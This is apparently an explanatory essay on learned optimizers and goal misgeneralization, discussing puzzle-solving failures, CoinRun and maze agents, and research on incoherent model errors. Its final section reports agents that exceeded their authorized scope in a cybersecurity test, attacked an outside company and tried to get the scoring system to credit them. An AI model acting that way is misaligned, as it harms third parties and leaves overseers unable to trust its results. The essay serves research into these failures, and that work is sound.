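Tower of Hanoi doesn't require search, since a short rule gives every move. A model that knows the rule and fails has therefore made a mistake in following it. An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues supports this explanation. They put the algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. If the models had failed because they couldn't find a method, being given the algorithm should have helped.

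But a fixed error rate doesn't fit all the results. With a fixed rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves on average, whatever the size of the tower. In the reported results, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before the 50th move with 12. The larger puzzle seems to have made each move less reliable, or led the model to use a different method.

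River Crossing is better evidence about search, because the player has to choose who crosses and when, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles applies to it. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and no solution exists with that boat for six or more pairs. A model that gave up on one of these puzzles would be right, and its score of zero would not be evidence about its ability to search.

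However, Claude failed the river-crossing puzzle with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It typically made its first mistake after about four moves, although it solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves. With three pairs, six people and a boat can each be on either bank, which gives at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, and the rules forbid many of these. The puzzle is solvable and a systematic search could easily fit within 64,000 tokens, so neither an impossible puzzle nor the output limit explains this failure.

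Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. If so, Claude may have solved the disk puzzles using a familiar rule, and had no equally reliable search to use when it didn't know a rule. Alternatively, it might have tried several crossings but misjudged which were legal. The position of the first mistake isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The audit of language models' answers to Go problems found both kinds of mistake.

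Shojaee and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before. Newer models may solve much larger versions of these puzzles, so the sizes at which the older ones failed shouldn't be taken as limits on language models in general. A newer model's success would also be ambiguous, since it could come from better search, fewer slips, or more examples of the same puzzles in training.

The *Comment* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a short program that prints the moves. For Tower of Hanoi, this would test whether a model knows the rule without requiring it to apply the rule a thousand times without error. It would be less useful for River Crossing, because a model could solve the puzzle by writing a standard search program that tries every arrangement, even if it couldn't carry out the search in its own reasoning.

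## Whether stronger generalization would make learned optimizers optimize in new situations

If a network fails to optimize in new situations only because its learned search is brittle, then making the search less brittle should let it optimize there. For example, the Sokoban network's plans faded on long paths until researchers multiplied a few of its weights by 1.2, after which it planned much longer paths. Trained update rules are also consistent with this, since dividing their updates by the width of the target network let them train much wider networks.

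In both cases, researchers adjusted a part whose function they knew. Engineers more often improve generalization by training a larger network on more varied data, which may improve something other than the search. If the delivery network trained on fifty cities instead of one, it might learn a planner that works in any city, or such good rules of thumb that it hardly needs a planner. A commenter on the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues suspected that if a network did something like tree search, a larger version trained the same way would not. A coauthor of the paper expected search to keep improving results in varied environments, as in the paper's model of when search helps.

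D(x), the fraction of the score lost when researchers disable the planner, could distinguish these outcomes. Suppose the delivery network scores 0.40 in an unfamiliar city and 0.35 without its planner, so D is 0.125. After training on more cities, it scores 0.90 there. If disabling the planner now lowers the score to 0.40, D is about 0.56, and the network has started to rely on search in the new city. If the score falls only to 0.85, D is about 0.06, and most of the improvement came from better heuristics.

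A network may also fail to optimize in a new situation for reasons other than brittleness. The search may be too long for one forward pass, or the network may output a memorized answer where its planner would do better.

### Procedure, knowledge and objective

Even a search procedure that works well in every situation needs accurate information about the situation and a way to score its options. The delivery network's procedure generates and compares routes. Its knowledge is the map and the travel times, and its objective is the measure it uses to score routes. Training rewarded fast deliveries, but the network may have learned to minimize distance.

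Suppose there are four routes to an address in a new city:

| Route | Length | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 14 km | 15 minutes |
| Old town | 8 km | 50 minutes |
| Bridge | 6 km | 10 minutes if open, 45 with the detour if closed |
| Ring road | 25 km | 40 minutes |

Suppose a bridge is closed when a network plans a route. If the network's knowledge fails, it treats the bridge as open. If its objective fails, it picks the shortest route instead of the quickest. If its procedure fails, it stops after generating one route, the ring road.

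| Procedure | Knowledge | Objective | Route chosen | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | Motorway | 15 minutes |
| Works | Works | Fails | Old town | 50 minutes |
| Works | Fails | Works | Bridge | 45 minutes |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Bridge | 45 minutes |
| Fails | Works or fails | Works or fails | Ring road | 40 minutes |

The last row covers four combinations, because a network that considers only one route will choose it regardless of its map and objective. Repairing the procedure changes the delivery time from 40 minutes to 15, 45 or 50, depending on the map and objective. The dispatcher also can't infer the objective from a van stuck at the bridge, because the bridge looks both shortest and quickest on the outdated map.

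Real networks may not separate the three neatly. For example, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is both knowledge about the game and the score its search uses to rank moves.

### When more competence does harm

If the network minimizes distance, repairing both its procedure and its knowledge makes this delivery ten minutes slower. A van that gets lost on the ring road and one that competently crosses the old town both arrive late. *2-D Robustness* argues more generally that a single measure of robustness, such as the drop in score on new inputs, doesn't show whether a system has broken down or is competently pursuing the wrong objective.

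The post therefore treats robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for how well the internal objective stays aligned with the base objective. It links failures of the two to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures. More robust capabilities are good only to the extent that the objective is robust too. If a system has a bad objective, brittleness can act as a safeguard, and better generalization may remove that safeguard.

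One commenter on the post thought that as systems grow, capability failures might go away while alignment failures get worse. The first claim is plausible, since larger networks usually make fewer mistakes on a given task. The second needs more support, because a larger network might also get better at distinguishing the intended objective from a similar one.

According to the post, nobody had an obvious way to measure the two quantities. A commenter proposed inferring a reward function from a system's behaviour in a new situation, then counting how many training steps another system needs to do equally well by that reward. More steps would indicate that the original system was more capable. But the inferred reward may be wrong if the original system plans badly.

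Another commenter asked why two quantities are better than one if behaviour doesn't divide into a planner and a reward function. The reply was that researchers usually have other information. For example, if a van drives through the old town, they could give its planner an accurate list of travel times. If the van still drives through the old town, a wrong objective becomes the more likely explanation.

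Even with perfect information, one change may affect both capabilities and goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It calls the split between capabilities and goals a sensible way to describe behaviour, but argues that better estimates reduce both kinds of failure. An agent that knows which targets it can reach is more capable and less likely to favour a problematic one. So the argument for harm is strongest where an improvement helps an agent reach targets without changing which ones it picks.

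### Games with the goal moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can keep their capabilities but lose their objective. They used video games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and scores only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

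The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They picked it up slightly more often than an agent would by accident, so the coin had some influence.

The agents went for the coin much more often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

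Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments:

- **Cheese in the corner.** A mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.
- **Colour or shape.** An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things.
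- **Keys and chests.** An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

In the first three games, the right goal and the wrong one earned the same reward in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and describes a case outside games. A model trained on correct labels might learn to predict either the correct label or the label its human engineer would give. These labels differ only on examples that fool the engineer.

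According to Langosco and colleagues, such failures require training levels varied enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, and another goal that correlates with the reward in training but not later. Variety alone therefore doesn't prevent the problem. The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in layout, which taught the agents to handle obstacles, but not in the coin's position. Similarly, transformers that fit a regression inside the prompt needed training tasks that were both numerous and varied in direction.

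It is also not obvious in advance which goal an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of predicting an agent's behavior in an unfamiliar environment from how it was trained. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and tests each in over 250 new environments.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

A low score could also mean that an agent has lost its skills. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checked for this by also scoring its agents on the wrong goal that the researchers suspected they were pursuing. The agents that missed the intended goal still did well on the suspected one, which training had never rewarded. The check is simple and convincing, but researchers first have to guess which wrong goal the agents might be pursuing.

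Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test. It asks whether an agent's path τ looks more like the pursuit of some goal or more like the result of a fixed rule, such as "turn left at every wall":

p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) · p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over rules d of p(τ | d) · p(d)

Here p(R) and p(d) are how plausible each goal R and each rule d is before anyone sees the path. When the reward is low, the agent counts as pursuing a wrong goal if p_agent is larger than p_device, and as having failed in its capabilities if p_device is larger.

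The researchers tried this on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they generated themselves. The test gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as for paths that reached the real goal. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route got only 0.07. These were clear cases, and the researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say which goals are plausible.

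### Competence without search

The agent could do all of this without an internal search. The rule "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce much of the behaviour in CoinRun. The maze behaviour is harder to explain with a simple rule, since a mouse that always moves up and right would get stuck, but the researchers didn't look for plans in the network's activations. The formula for p_agent also depends only on the path, so a lookup table with good directions to the corner would count as an agent. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization".

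The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The two share most of their network. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall.

The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor were looking for the positions the critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although the reward was for the coin. Anyone who found the critic inside the network and took it for the agent's objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

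### Systems without a single objective

The disagreement between actor and critic fits a more general doubt about learned optimizers. One commenter on the 2019 paper thought it plausible that training will produce systems that can use broad capabilities in fairly new domains, but without "two clean parts", one for capabilities and one for the objective. Such a system would have no single obvious objective off-distribution. The commenter thought this would undercut the paper's account of mesa-optimization.

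The commenter's example was people, who are capable in many new situations but seldom have one goal that explains everything they do. Someone may want a family, then find public service more fulfilling and devote their life to it. The commenter suspected, without being sure, that a mixed design is also more efficient than a clean one, mainly because humans and animals seem to be built that way.

On this view, better generalization could make a system competent in more situations without making it pursue the same goal in all of them. The policy that switches between stored routines and searches is a simple example. Improving each routine would make the policy more capable, but it would still do whatever the switch selected.

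Another participant replied that this might be worse for safety. A system that can change its objective might follow rules at first and later drop them, much as a person who never thought strategically might start to after reading something. The same participant suggested that if clean systems are safer and nearly as efficient, engineers could use tools for inspecting networks to force a clean separation. The first commenter answered that mixed systems could be either more or less dangerous, and that the aim was only to predict what ordinary training would produce.

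Neither side had experiments, but the CoinRun results give each some support. The agents behaved consistently enough that one wrong goal could describe what they did, but their critic had learned a different goal. The results also come from a single game, in which moving right was nearly always correct. A system that works across many domains has more opportunities to pursue different goals.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

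The two views suggest different patterns of failure. A system with one wrong objective should tend to fail in the same way each time it attempts a task, while a system with no stable objective might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are by splitting them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

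Suppose a customer wants a parcel at noon. A van that always arrives 6 minutes late has an average squared error of 36, all of it from bias. A van that arrives 6 minutes early half the time and 6 minutes late the other half has the same error, all of it from variance. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error, so it is 0 for the first van and 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about how the models would behave in safety-relevant situations. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts at each question. On questions that led to longer reasoning, a larger share of the models' errors were inconsistent. In their summary, they call a version of this result their most robust finding.

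Longer reasoning may simply mean that a question is harder, so they also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was about as accurate but noticeably less consistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the answer choices than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

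Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models notice and correct mistakes. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, because the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged.

The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay by RobertM, points out that in the Gemma 3 family, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions.

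Even where incoherence rises, the larger model may be more reliable. For example, if bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 1, total error drops from 12 to 2, but incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. RobertM argues that a model with almost no errors could even have an incoherence near 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

In a reply to the essay, one of the paper's researchers accepted some of the criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researcher also noted that the paper had not studied whether the errors within a single attempt agree with each other. This matters for the question of objectives because an agent could pick a goal at random at the start of each level and then pursue it competently to the end. Its failures would vary from run to run, so its incoherence would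 be high, even though it had a clear goal in every run.

The CoinRun agents repeatedly missed the coin in the same way, so nearly all of their error would be bias, yet they may have had no internal objective. Consistency across attempts is therefore limited evidence for either view. The paper also needed tasks with a known right answer, and it didn't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

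An earlier version of the idea relied on opinion. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the paper, asked one group of people to rank 60 animals, humans, AI models and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single goal. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only eleven people did the ranking, and a reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that an agent can seem less coherent while being more goal-directed.

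### Transformers trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on learned optimizers. They asked whether a network gets better at optimizing before or after it learns what to optimize. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl, which curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. A hand-written optimizer generated 20,000 paths towards b, each with 4,096 steps of equal length. The researchers then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million weights to predict the next step from the current position and write it out digit by digit.

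In the test, each transformer followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger models stayed on course for longer and ended closer to b. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so the researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective before they became reliable optimizers. If learned optimizers in general developed in this order, larger ones would be pursuing the right objective by the time they were competent enough to be dangerous.

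RobertM objects that bias in a small model can come from a lack of ability. A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the lowest point is 0 and the model starts once from −8 and once from 8. The possible results include:

| What the model does | End points | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads correctly for 0 but stops halfway | −4 and 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Heads for 4 instead of 0 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 0 |
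| Heads for 0 but drifts to the right because of rounding errors | 4 and 4 | 16 | 0 |

The second model, which has the wrong target, gets the same scores as the third, which has the right target but makes a systematic mistake in pursuing it. A fall in bias could therefore mean that larger models learned a better objective or that they made fewer systematic mistakes.

The experiment also left out the conditions that caused trouble in CoinRun. The test and training starting points came from around the same lowest point, so the models were never tested off-distribution. Every training path led towards b, and there was no second target that a model could confuse with it. As with trained update rules, a loop outside the network applied its steps, and the network did not need to compare candidates.

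The paper splits bias further, into departures from the training objective and flaws in that objective. It raises the concern that as models become more capable, the departures and the variance will shrink towards zero, leaving only the flaws in the objective. The CoinRun agents are a reason to doubt that the departures always shrink. Their reward was correct and they became very good at the game, but they still missed the coin off-distribution. A wrong goal that happens to match the right one on the paper's familiar inputs would not show up there as bias.

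Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model that keeps writing or acting is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM's essay replies with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the passage, systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them because it doesn't pick systems at random. This reply is convincing, because the rarity of optimizers matters less than whether training rewards behaving like one, and companies now train models to complete long tasks.

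### Agents that exceed their authorized scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went beyond their authorized scope and attacked an outside company, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents put much of their effort into getting the test's scoring system to give them credit.

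This is strong evidence that the agents could work towards a result for days in a situation their developers had not intended. It counts against expecting that capable models will generally fail only by becoming confused. But one incident doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the agents may not have been far off-distribution, since models often train on tasks with automatic scoring.

The behaviour also fits several accounts of what happened inside the models. They might have an internal objective of scoring well that they pursue in many situations. They might have learned habits for passing tests that apply only when something looks like a test. Or they might have compared plans in their written reasoning, with no search inside any single forward pass. These accounts differ in what the agents would do with no score to gain, and observers can't tell from the incident alone which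 is right. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" drove the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Researchers could start by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the score but keeping the task the same, and then look for the parts of the model that respond.
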